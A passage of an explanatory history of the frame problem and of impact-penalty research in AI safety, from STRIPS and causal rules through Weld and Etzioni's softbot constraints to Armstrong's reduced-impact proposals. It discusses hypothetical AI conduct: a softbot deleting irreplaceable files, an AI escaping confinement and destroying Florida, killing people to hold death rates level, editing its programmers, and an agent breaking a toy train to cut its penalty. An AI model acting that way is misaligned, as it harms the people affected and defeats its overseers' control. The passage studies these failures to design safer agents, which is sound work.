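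This depends on the completeness assumption. If the designer forgot that kicking a vase can break it, the axiom implies that an intact vase stays intact when kicked. Leaving "vase intact" off a Del list in STRIPS is the same error, but the consequences in logic are more awkward. A reasoner using Reiter's 1980 frame default withdraws the conclusion when it sees shards, whereas one using the successor state axiom reaches a contradiction. The designer has in effect applied the law of inertia in advance, by deciding that no other causes exist. Adding an action also requires revising the axiom of every fluent that the action changes.

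Thielscher (1999) also objects, in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, that successor state axioms settle how to write down what stays the same but still leave a program to infer it. To carry 40 facts through ten actions, the program applies an axiom 400 times, mostly to find that nothing has changed.

### The suitcase with two locks

In the title of his 1991 paper, Reiter called his solution simple "(sometimes)". The exceptions are domains with indirect effects, where an action changes one thing and a general law then changes another. In an example from *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher 1997), someone flips a switch and the light goes out, a person stumbles over a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television, the television implodes, and a fire alarm goes off. Lin calls these "indirect or side effects", but "side effect" means something different in AI safety. When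 someone flips a switch to get light, the light is an indirect effect of the flip, but it is also the purpose, so it is not a side effect in that sense.

A designer could write every indirect effect into the description of the action, but the number of laws needed grows quickly. Suppose one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb. Thielscher counts 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws for toggling that switch, one for each combination of switch positions, so ten circuits need 2,048. Stating the general law once and letting the reasoner work out the consequences is far easier.

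Fangzhen Lin's example from 1995 shows what can go wrong. As *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) describes it, a suitcase has two locks and a spring that opens it when both locks are up. The general law is a constraint that every possible state has to satisfy:

$$up(L_1) \land up(L_2) \rightarrow open.$$

At the start, lock 1 is down, lock 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Somebody flips lock 1 up. The suitcase should spring open.

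To test minimal change here, one needs an exact definition, and Marianne Winslett had given one in 1988. Let S be the state before the action, E the action's direct effects and B the constraints, and let Diff(S, S′) be the set of fluents that differ between S and S′. Then S′ is a possible next state if it satisfies E and B, and no other state S″ that satisfies them has

$$\mathrm{Diff}(S,S'') \subsetneq \mathrm{Diff}(S,S').$$

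Like circumscription, the measure compares sets by inclusion, not size. With lock 1 up, four states of the suitcase remain to check.

| State after lock 1 goes up | Changed fluents | Possible next state? |
|---|---|---|
| lock 2 up, suitcase open | lock 1, suitcase | yes |
| lock 2 down, suitcase closed | lock 1, lock 2 | yes |
| lock 2 down, suitcase open | lock 1, lock 2, suitcase | no, a smaller set of changes suffices |
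| lock 2 up, suitcase closed | lock 1 | no, it breaks the constraint |

Winslett's definition thus allows the suitcase to open, but it also allows lock 2 to snap shut while the suitcase stays closed. Earlier-first minimisation can't distinguish between these outcomes, because there is only one action and all the changes happen in the same step.

The constraint is true, and so is its reversed form. If lock 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, then lock 2 is down. Somebody looking at the suitcase can reason this way, but flipping lock 1 doesn't push lock 2 down. Thielscher makes the same point with a bulb that is lit exactly when two switches are closed. The formula for this circuit supports inferences in every direction, but causation runs only from the switches to the bulb.

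### Minimising causes

The remedy that several researchers reached in the mid-1990s was to write general laws with a direction. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replace the constraint by a rule that one can apply forwards but not backwards:

$$up(L_1) \land up(L_2) \Rightarrow open.$$

They define a possible next state S′ by a test in which every fact has to earn its place:

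$$S' = \{L : (S \cap S') \cup E \vdash_C L\}.$$

Here L ranges over facts and their negations, S ∩ S′ contains whatever has not changed, and ⊢_C means "is derivable using the rules in C". To test a proposed state, one takes its unchanged facts and the action's direct effects, and checks whether these and the rules yield exactly that state.

In the first proposed state, the suitcase opens and lock 2 stays up. The unchanged fact is "lock 2 up", and the direct effect is "lock 1 up". The rule derives "open" from these, so the test recovers the whole state. In the second, lock 2 snaps shut and the suitcase stays closed. The unchanged fact is "suitcase closed", and the direct effect is again "lock 1 up". The rule needs both locks up and can't be applied backwards, so "lock 2 down" can't be derived and the state fails. If the old constraint replaces the rule, "lock 1 up" and "suitcase closed" do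 imply "lock 2 down", so the same state passes. McCain and Turner prove that the test with ordinary constraints always gives the same results as Winslett's minimal change, so the fault lies in the undirected constraint.

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, keeps the situation calculus and adds a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which is true if something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase law becomes

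$$up(L_1,s) \land up(L_2,s) \rightarrow Caused(open, true, s).$$

The reasoner minimises the set of causes, then adds a frame axiom under which a fluent without a cause keeps its old value. Nothing causes lock 2 to go down, so it stays up. Both locks are then up, which causes the suitcase to open. Gustafsson and Doherty observe that Lin's method is almost the same as their own with Occlude, although the two were developed separately. In both, the reasoner minimises the reasons for change and derives the changes from them.

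The meaning of "caused" remained in dispute. Peter Grünwald objected in an online debate that Lin's predicate was less clearly defined than his own causal operator, which denotes an intervention that sets a variable to a value. Sandewall replied by quoting Lin's definition, in which something unspecified causes the fluent to have its value, and asked what the difference was. The answer hardly matters for the suitcase, because the designer chooses the rule's direction by hand. A machine that had to learn such rules from observation would need something closer to Grünwald's definition, because the constraint and its reversed form fit the observed states equally well.

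A directed rule can also show that an action is impossible. One example has a dead turkey and the rule that being dead causes not walking. Under minimal change, an action whose direct effect is that the turkey walks brings it back to life, since a walking turkey has to be alive. McCain and Turner find no possible next state, because nothing in the action or the rules causes the turkey to be alive, and they conclude that nobody can perform the action.

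McCain and Turner treat prohibitions in the same way. An emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, and block 2 is already yellow. If the decree were treated as a law of nature, painting block 1 yellow would make block 2 change colour. They therefore write the decree as a rule that derives a contradiction whenever both blocks are yellow, which makes it impossible to paint block 1 yellow. This description cannot represent a painter who disobeys the decree and produces two yellow blocks.

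Causal rules have their own failures. Suppose a designer writes that not being alive causes being dead, and that being dead causes not being alive. In Gustafsson and Doherty's logic each change then justifies the other, and a healthy person can die at any moment for no reason. They forbid such loops among rules that take effect at once, but this excludes some true laws. McCain and Turner's test avoids this failure because each derivation has to start from an unchanged fact or a direct effect. The suitcase is also still hard to represent. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) points out that while both locks are up, nobody can simply close the suitcase, and raises the problem of representing a person who holds it shut against the spring. That person acts to keep the world as it is, and an action whose effect is no change fits badly in a formalism where the absence of change needs no cause.

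Later work has nevertheless kept the approach. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of planning with logic programs, defines next states as those that one can recover from the unchanged facts, the direct effects and the causal laws.

### Fluents exempt from inertia

Before directed rules were introduced, Lifschitz proposed a simpler repair, which limits the facts that inertia applies to. In 1990 he considered a lamp with two switches that is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up and the lamp is off. When somebody flips switch 1 up, minimal change allows the lamp to come on, but it equally allows switch 2 to drop and the lamp to stay off. Lifschitz puts the switches "in the frame" and leaves the lamp out, and the reasoner minimises change only among the fluents in the frame. The reasoner then rejects the outcome in which switch 2 drops, because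 both switches change, whereas only switch 1 changes if the lamp comes on.

This works because the switches completely fix the state of the lamp, but the suitcase's law specifies only when it has to open. With "open" outside the frame, nothing determines whether the suitcase is open while a lock is down, and it could open when somebody paints it. Thielscher argues more generally that some fluents fit into neither class. A switch that a person moves by hand in one circuit and a magnet moves in another would have to be in the frame for the first and outside it for the second.

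By 1994 Lifschitz and G. Neelakantan Kartha had added a third class of fluents, those that a particular action releases from inertia. For example, after someone spins the cylinder of a revolver, the gun may or may not be ready to fire, so it would be unsafe to assume that nothing has changed. The release lasts for that one step, after which inertia applies again.

The action language C, introduced in 1998, is a format for describing actions that lets designers choose, for each fluent, when a value needs no cause. Declaring a fluent "inertial" means that if it keeps its previous value, that value needs no further cause. Declaring a value "default" means that it needs no cause, whatever the situation was before. For example, if "closed" is inertial, a door that somebody has opened stays open until something shuts it. If "closed" is the default, as it would be for a door with a spring, the door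 shuts by itself at the next step unless something holds it open.

Treating everything as inertial can give wrong answers. Gustafsson and Doherty describe a room with two air ducts that becomes stuffy two time steps after both ducts are blocked. When somebody unblocks a duct, the room stays stuffy for ever, because the rules include a cause for the air going bad but none for it clearing. They repair this by adding a rule for the recovery. *Delayed Effects of Actions* (1998) also considers the "natural death" of fluents, a term that could apply to the load of a gun left unused for years.

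### Events that nature brings about

The door and the stuffy room change by themselves, but a successor state axiom allows a fluent to change only when an action occurs. In 1996 Reiter resolved this conflict by treating such events as actions with no agent, which he called natural actions. A natural action must occur at the time the laws of physics predict, unless something earlier prevents it.

Suppose a robot pushes a vase off a shelf 1.25 metres high. The vase takes about half a second to fall, so "the vase hits the floor" is a natural action due at 0.5 seconds. Reiter counts a sequence of events as a possible history only if it contains every natural action that was due. If the robot catches the vase at 0.3 seconds, the impact is no longer possible, so a possible history can leave it out. But the robot cannot do nothing until 0.8 seconds and then wipe the shelf while the vase is still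 falling, because that history leaves out an impact that was due.

Inertia survives in this scheme, but the designer has to choose the fluents carefully. The vase's height changes continuously, so it can't persist from one event to the next. The fact that the vase is falling can persist from the push to the catch or the impact, and during that time the height is a function of the time since the push. The 1985 note about the ball on the curved track described the same choice. The designer also adds the impact to γ⁺ in the axiom for "broken", alongside dropping, and leaves the rest of the axiom unchanged.

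With natural actions, a program can work out what would happen if the robot did nothing, by leaving out the robot's actions and keeping nature's. But it can't tell who is to blame from the kind of action alone. The impact that breaks a vase is a natural action whether a draught or the robot pushed the vase off the shelf, so the program has to look further back in the history to see whether the robot pushed it.

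## 1994: planners told not to disturb

While logicians were repairing the prediction that nothing else changes when an agent acts, two planning researchers at the University of Washington turned it into an instruction to change nothing else. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two machines that follow their instructions and do damage. A construction robot told to fill a pothole mends the road but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable manuscripts that nobody had backed up to tape.

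The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Asimov's robots must obey orders unless doing so would break this law. Weld and Etzioni wanted a definition of harm that was precise enough for a planning program to use and that the program could check quickly as it planned. They offered theirs to show the kind of technical problems such a law raises, and did not claim it was the right one.

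### Softbots and other people's files

The disk example came from the Washington group's own work on softbots (software robots), which took a goal from a user, worked out a sequence of UNIX commands to achieve it, and ran them. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) explain why a sound planner is not safe enough for this. It produces only plans that achieve the goal, but those plans may have different side effects. For example, a softbot could free disk space by compressing old files or by deleting manuscripts.

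The group had already met a smaller version of the problem. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) defined UWL, a goal language for planners that don't know all the facts. Its co-author Steve Hanks is the Hanks of the Yale shooting problem. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes how the group's softbot Rodney used UWL. It updates a report they had circulated since November 1992. Suppose the user wants to find the file named core-dump, and Rodney is given the goal that some file has that name. Rodney can achieve this by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and if the user then wants core-dump deleted, the paper is lost. UWL therefore has "find-out" goals, which require Rodney to learn whether something is true without changing it. It also has "hands-off" goals, which forbid a plan from changing a given fact. The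 report's example of a hands-off goal stops Rodney from deleting any file, even if a copy exists.

Weld and Etzioni trace their main idea to work on "goal conflict" by Robert Wilensky and Marc Luria at Berkeley. Luria (1987), in *Expressing Concern*, describes KIP, the planner in a program that answered questions about UNIX. When a user asks how to move the file paul to the file mary, the program gives the command *mv paul mary* and adds that if mary exists, it will be deleted. KIP records that users have a standing interest in keeping the contents of their files, but it turns this interest into a goal about a particular file only when a plan threatens that file. Each such concern has a degree that reflects how likely the damage is and how much it would matter. KIP ignores minor concerns, mentions moderate ones to the user, and changes the plan for serious ones. This weighing is closer to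 an impact penalty than anything Weld and Etzioni proposed. However, KIP only gave advice and left the user to type the command, whereas a softbot runs the command itself, so a warning may come too late.

### Two constraints and a goal between them

The stricter of Weld and Etzioni's two constraints is dont-disturb. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of putting particular objects in place of the variables in C,

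$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ W_j \models C\theta.$$

The sign ⊨ means "implies". Every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after each action. The paper's example is a rule that all of Gore's files are protected against reading. If his plan file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it readable, but it may not make any of his other files readable.

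The "if" clause also prevents conflicts between constraints. Ordinary rules of the form "keep C true" can contradict one another, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

Weld and Etzioni push this to an extreme with dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)). No world could satisfy an order to make "P and not P" true. As a dont-disturb constraint, they write, it is perfectly legal and forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P. To get this result one has to apply the definition to the two halves separately. If P(a) is true at the start, the half P(x) keeps it true, and if P(a) is false, the half ¬P(x) keeps it false, so that for every j

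$$P(a) \text{ in } W_j \ \equiv\ P(a) \text{ in } W_0.$$

(Applied to the sentence as a whole, the definition forbids nothing, because no state makes the contradiction true and so there is nothing to preserve. The planner's check works on a version of the constraint split into its conjuncts, which gives the intended result.)

Dont-disturb is the law of inertia with the exceptions removed. Lifschitz's 1985 reasoner used the same equivalence to infer where the blocks were after one was moved, and Weld and Etzioni's planner uses it to reject plans. The logicians' law covers every fluent in the language, whereas dont-disturb covers only those the designer names. If the designer named every fluent, the agent couldn't change anything, but if the designer names only a few, kinds of damage that nobody foresaw are still allowed.

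Weld and Etzioni knew some of the work on logics of action. They thank Hanks, discuss a temporal logic of Shoham's, and mention the ramification problem by name. But they cite nothing by McCarthy, Reiter or Lifschitz, and they do not connect the "P and not P" constraint with inertia.

For less serious matters they define restore, which applies only to the final state Wₙ and takes account of the goal G:

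$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ (W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta).$$

Under restore(compressed(f)), a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them for a message if it compresses them again afterwards. Under dont-disturb(compressed(f)), it could not uncompress them at all. Restore allows changes that the goal itself requires, so if the user asks for a file to be uncompressed, the softbot doesn't compress it again on finishing. Doing so would be an example of the perverse behaviour that AI safety researchers later named offsetting.

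The user's goal ranks below dont-disturb and above restore. A softbot that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files should refuse the request. If it can do what the user wants only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should do so. The formula for restore makes an exception for the file only when the goal logically implies that it is uncompressed. If the change is merely unavoidable, the plan counts as untidy, but the softbot carries it out anyway.

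Neither constraint fits the pothole robot well. Its steamroller has to stand on the road during the work, which a dont-disturb constraint to keep the road clear would forbid. A restore constraint permits this, but the goal takes priority over it, so a robot that can't remove the oil would fill the hole and leave the slick. The robot would need a constraint that applies only at the end and still takes priority over the goal, and Weld and Etzioni don't define one.

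### Deleting paper.tex

To protect the manuscripts, the user gives the softbot the constraint

$$\textit{dont-disturb}\,(written.to.tape(f) \lor isa(f,file)),$$

which forbids it to delete a file that is not on tape. The planner works by choosing a goal it has not yet achieved and adding an action that achieves it. Before adding the action, it compares each effect E with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect breaks the constraint. For the effect ¬P and the constraint P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q. If the result is "false", no conflict is possible and the planner adds the action.

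Suppose the planner considers *rm paper.tex*, the UNIX command that deletes paper.tex. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and violation returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the deletion is forbidden exactly when the file has no copy on tape. The planner can then try four repairs.

| Repair | When it is available | For *rm paper.tex* | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex exists | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
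| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition S, and the planner can make S false beforehand | No, because the deletion has no such condition | Proportional to the size of S |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the violation condition is false after the action | Yes, by copying the file to tape first | The time to work out what must hold before the action |
| Refuse | Always | Yes, by looking for another way to free space | Constant |

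If the planner evades, it plans to copy paper.tex to tape and then delete the original. Confronting would help with the command in Luria's example. Moving paul to mary destroys the old mary only if a file of that name exists, so a planner could rename mary before making the move.

Each call to `violation` takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects of the action and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint. Checking an action with three effects against a constraint with two statements takes about six comparisons, and checking it against twenty such constraints takes about 120. These checks take little compute, but the total planning time is harder to predict. Refusing an action removes a branch of the search, which may speed it up, but it may also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever.

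Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world and can express more than their constraints. They rejected it because the planner would have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and might have to examine every plan. They also rejected having the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, because that would take too long. Impact penalties later used the optimisation that Weld and Etzioni had avoided.

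### Cleaning up

The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring restore constraints. It then goes through the plan and adds a cleanup goal wherever an action undoes something that was true at the start and that a restore constraint covers. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Cleaning can also make a mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter knocks crumbs onto the floor, so the planner applies the same test to the cleaning actions and may end up sweeping the floor or catching the crumbs.

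This procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess can't be cleaned up, the second stage fails, even though the other action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni could have let the planner go back and reconsider its choice, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal. They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible. They probably looked at only a few cases. In July 1994 Etzioni and Weld described the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", so they had presumably worked through these cases on paper.

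### A world with one agent in it

The method assumes, as classical planning usually does, that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes except through its actions, and that each action is a single step with entirely predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni use a starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the command is given. Because only the agent changes anything, this is also the state that would now exist if the agent had done nothing, so the starting-state and inaction baselines coincide. The agent therefore caused any difference between W₀ and Wⱼ.

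Even so, they explain the constraint informally in stricter terms than the formula, which leaves open which version to follow. The informal version requires that none of the agent's actions makes C false. Suppose C is the condition that Gore's plan file is protected, and the file is readable at the start. If the agent protects the file and later makes it readable again, the later action makes C false, but the formula allows it because C was already false at the start.

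The assumption about who acts matters far more. Suppose a colleague deletes a manuscript while the softbot is printing something else. Under the formula, the softbot's plan has violated dont-disturb, and a restore constraint would require it to bring the manuscript back. The planner's check would not count this as a violation, because it examines the effects of the softbot's actions and does not compare states. The formula and the check are sure to agree only where nobody else acts, which was never true of UNIX. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal note in their report on Rodney that users continually log in and out and that files are renamed or deleted, and they conclude that no agent can have a complete model of the system.

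Weld and Etzioni's other important assumption is that the description of an action lists every change it makes. They ban general laws, and with them indirect effects. If an action moves block A from B to C, its description has to state that B is now clear, because the planner can't use a general law that defines "clear" as having nothing on top. This makes checking a constraint fast, since the planner only has to read a list. But if the description of *rm* omits an effect, the planner will wrongly conclude that it has obeyed a constraint against that effect.

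### Eggs, and the half of the law about inaction

Asimov's robots also have to prevent harm that others cause. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it stops people from harming themselves, and see a primitive form of this in software that makes users confirm before deleting all their files. They sketch an extension in which each constraint names the agents it applies to. A constraint that names "self" works as before. If it names "Sam", the softbot also cleans up after Sam and tries to prevent him from violating the constraint. If it names "everyone", the softbot does this for all users.

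They distrusted this extension. The softbot doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might compress a file that a colleague has just opened, and it can't easily tell when the colleague has finished. They expected users to find a vigilant softbot extremely annoying. An agent that lacks information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for imminent danger.

Some goals also justify changes that nobody can undo. Weld and Etzioni give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette, which Krakovna and colleagues also used in 2018, and ask, "How many?" Protecting every egg with dont-disturb rules out the omelette, while protecting them with restore sets no limit on how many the planner breaks, because it abandons each cleanup goal it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni suggest a third constraint, min-consume, for valuable resources, and call an agent that obeys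 it thrifty. But the agent may have to examine every plan to find the thriftiest one, and they had set out to avoid that much computation.

Their open questions include whether constraints of this kind are the right way to represent harm at all, and whether an agent can handle trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory. They consider the most important to be how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

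### The reply from teams of people and agents

Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, respond directly to the call to arms. They study agents that work in teams with people and must judge when to make a decision themselves and when to hand it to a human. They argue that people who deal with such agents want safety guarantees that may go beyond what the agent considers best. They model the problem as a Markov decision process and add four types of constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour. They change the standard algorithm for finding the best policy so that the policy obeys the constraints, prove that the new algorithm is correct, and report results from a real-world deployment.

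A Markov decision process allows uncertain effects, which Weld and Etzioni had excluded. It also brings back the search for the best course of action, now within limits that no amount of reward can override. Because a constraint can require behaviour, doing nothing no longer satisfies every set of constraints, and a designer can write constraints that conflict. The constraints apply to the agent's behaviour, not to how far the world has moved from an earlier state, so they need no reference point. In 2009 the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper, whose formula still contained a reference point.

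## 2012 to 2017: penalties on impact enter AI safety

In 2012 the instruction to change nothing else reappeared among people who worried about machines far more capable than softbots. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (Armstrong 2012) on the online forum LessWrong, probably in February, since a post of 28 February links to it. He imagined an AI that exists to make paperclips and is capable enough to fill the universe with them, and asked readers whether they knew of existing mathematics that could make the idea of reduced impact rigorous.

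Armstrong reasoned that the most important thing to know about a superintelligent AI is its goal. If the AI has little impact, its goal matters much less, because the world with it resembles the world without it. A designer could therefore measure impact by comparing the two worlds.

Armstrong defines the world without the AI by having a first AI write the program for a second. The program travels through a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. Let P₁ be the probabilities of future worlds if the program arrives, and P₀ the probabilities if it doesn't. The first AI's reward grows with each paperclip only up to a thousand, so even a moderate penalty can outweigh it.

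Comparing P₁ and P₀ world by world does not work. Almost every possible world either contains the second AI at work or does not, so it has a probability near zero on one side of the comparison. The differences then add up to about 2, the maximum, whatever the AI does. Armstrong therefore groups together worlds that agree on a long list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the price of circus tickets. The penalty for a set of such groups W is

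$$\sum_W |P_1(W) - P_0(W)|.$$

Armstrong's list works like a planner's list of fluents, in that two worlds count as the same if they match on every item. A planner's designer lists facts that matter to the task, but Armstrong wanted millions of unrelated ones, including facts nobody needs to care about, such as those about circus tickets. He hoped that an AI could not take over the world without changing something on the list, though he admitted that the AI might falsify the measurements.

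### The hurricane objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that such an AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the effects of its own existence. In his example, someone asks an AI that only answers questions whether a certain program ever halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

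A reasoner that predicts by the law of inertia corrects its beliefs when a prediction turns out to be wrong, whereas an agent with this penalty has a reason to change Florida to match the prediction.

Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for his help, disagreed with Yudkowsky on two grounds. The AI can always do nothing, which costs no penalty. If its reward U lies between 0 and 1, any plan that it prefers to doing nothing must satisfy

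$$U - R \geq 0, \quad \text{so} \quad R \leq U \leq 1,$$

where R is the penalty. The designer needs a measure on which massive nanotechnology always costs more than 1 while some useful plans cost less than they earn.

Christiano also pointed out that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict. If a hurricane forms when an odd number of a million events happen, and those events include the person's sneeze and a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is one half whether or not the person sneezes. The AI therefore expects the sneeze to have no effect and has nothing to cancel.

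Another commenter, wedrifid, replied with an example of an effect the AI could foresee, in which the answer "yes" proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would reveal even more. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the proposal. Christiano defended only a narrow version, in which the penalty covers a single hour. Before the hour ends, people destroy everything in the AI's box except its answer, which they read after the hour is over. This discourages the AI from breaking out during the hour but does not limit the answer's later effects. Christiano doubted that Armstrong's larger aim, a low-impact AI that does useful work, was possible.

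### An AI that nobody switched on

Armstrong returned to the subject in several more posts and then wrote up the ideas with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015 that appeared online in May 2017, give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here u is the AI's goal, such as filtering spam, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They put a limit on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact.

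Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. With this comparison, the designer doesn't have to define "doing nothing" for a machine in the middle of a task. But the AI's mere existence then counts as a difference, since people who know that an AI is running behave differently. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box, mainly to stop people from seeing whether it is on. They also note that if the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the world under ¬X would not stay without the AI for long.

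The penalty should ignore flukes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins the election as a result. Any trifle could have decided so close a vote, and nobody could have predicted this one, so they compare probabilities beforehand, not outcomes afterwards. Let V_w be the values of billions of variables in world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. One version of the penalty is

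$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|.$$

Taking the largest difference has a drawback that the 2012 sum did not. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to take any of 1,000 forms, and that with the AI it is equally likely to take any of 1,000 entirely different forms. No probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001, although the AI has ruled out everything that could have happened without it. The sum of the differences is 2, its maximum. R is large when an AI forces the future into a few forms, which is the case they feared most, and they say that "softer" versions might also work.

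They also propose to measure impact by how hard it is to detect. An ideal observer receives random samples of data from the world fifty years on, and the measure is the share of the data that the observer needs to tell whether the AI ever ran. The paper uses this share directly as the penalty R. This is the wrong way round, because the observer needs more data to detect an AI that leaves few traces, so that AI receives a larger penalty. A designer would have to invert the measure.

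### Letting the wanted effects through

An AI with no impact is useless, so the obvious remedy is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something helpful. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI accepts an R of at most 1/μ, so lowering μ from 100 to 10 raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.1. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that one small step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might also be no safe setting, because news that an AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the later development of AI, and then every useful action would have a large impact.

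They therefore try to exempt the wanted effect. Suppose that the AI's only job is to send a message O, and that a device sends a random message if the AI stays off. The penalty becomes

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)|.$$

This penalty compares the world in which the AI sent O with one in which the device happened to send the same message. Whatever people do because of the message happens in both worlds and cancels out. An escape by the AI happens in only one, so the penalty still counts it. The penalty does not limit how harmful the message itself can be.

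A variant makes the exemption depend on success. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or the device picks one at random, and the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. With the AI off, the chance that they announce a success is 1 in 1,000. The AI has to make the world resemble one in which the owners were lucky, so it raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway.

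Armstrong's posts developed a way to get a large effect from AIs that each try to have little impact. *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon. In *High impact from low impact* (Armstrong, 2015), one AI supplies the x-coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid and another supplies the y-coordinate, and each assumes that the other's signal will fail. The laser misses if only one coordinate is correct, so each AI calculates that giving the right number will change almost nothing. Both therefore give the right number, and the laser destroys the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can notice that the other is on. Armstrong added that one of them might build a third agent that behaves well if the other AI is off and wildly if it is on.

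Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could learn a general idea of low impact from cases where the other AI is off and then apply it everywhere. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits those cases equally well. They compared this rule to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" and found no easy way to exclude such artificial categories. Fodor's fridgeons pose the same difficulty for the law of inertia.

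### Pink cars

Yudkowsky collected the objections in Arbital's *Low impact*, written in 2016 for a website of explanatory articles. He considers a penalty in proportion to the expected distance between two outcomes,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \rVert\,\big],$$

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and πₖ the policy under consideration. Even with a perfect measure of distance, an AI told to cure cancer might keep the world's death rate at its old level by killing people. It might also edit its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had done nothing. And because any action disturbs the weather, the AI might see no extra cost in steering a storm to wherever it finds one useful.

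A penalty on impact should not lead an AI that paints all cars pink to stop the owners from noticing. A designer could exempt every consequence of the finished task, but that would also exempt pink paint made of machines that copy themselves and eat bystanders. Exempting only the consequences that people like would require the long list of human values that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky also considers exempting consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, and few release self-copying machines. But this rule would let an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant release a typical amount of radiation, when it should release as little as it can. Weld and Etzioni had exempted only the changes that a goal logically requires, which would not include the owners' surprise.

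He still thought a reliable measure of impact would be useful, because it could pick out the large effects of a plan for human operators to approve or reject. He thought Armstrong's suggestions had mostly been shot down by critics but were better than "staring blankly at the problem".

### The idea reaches machine learning

In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, brought the idea of penalizing impact to machine-learning researchers. Their example was an office-cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal discussion of the problem.

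A designer can subtract points if a robot breaks a vase while moving a box, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, and a reward for moving the box doesn't account for any of them.

They first consider a penalty on the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state and the initial one, and call it "very naive". The distance grows when anything changes, whoever caused it. If a colleague carries the vase to the kitchen, the robot can lower its penalty by getting in the way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues later tested such an agent in a small simulated room where a toy train runs around a track (*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019). The agent broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Breaking the train also counted as a change, but evidently carried a smaller penalty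 than letting the train keep moving.

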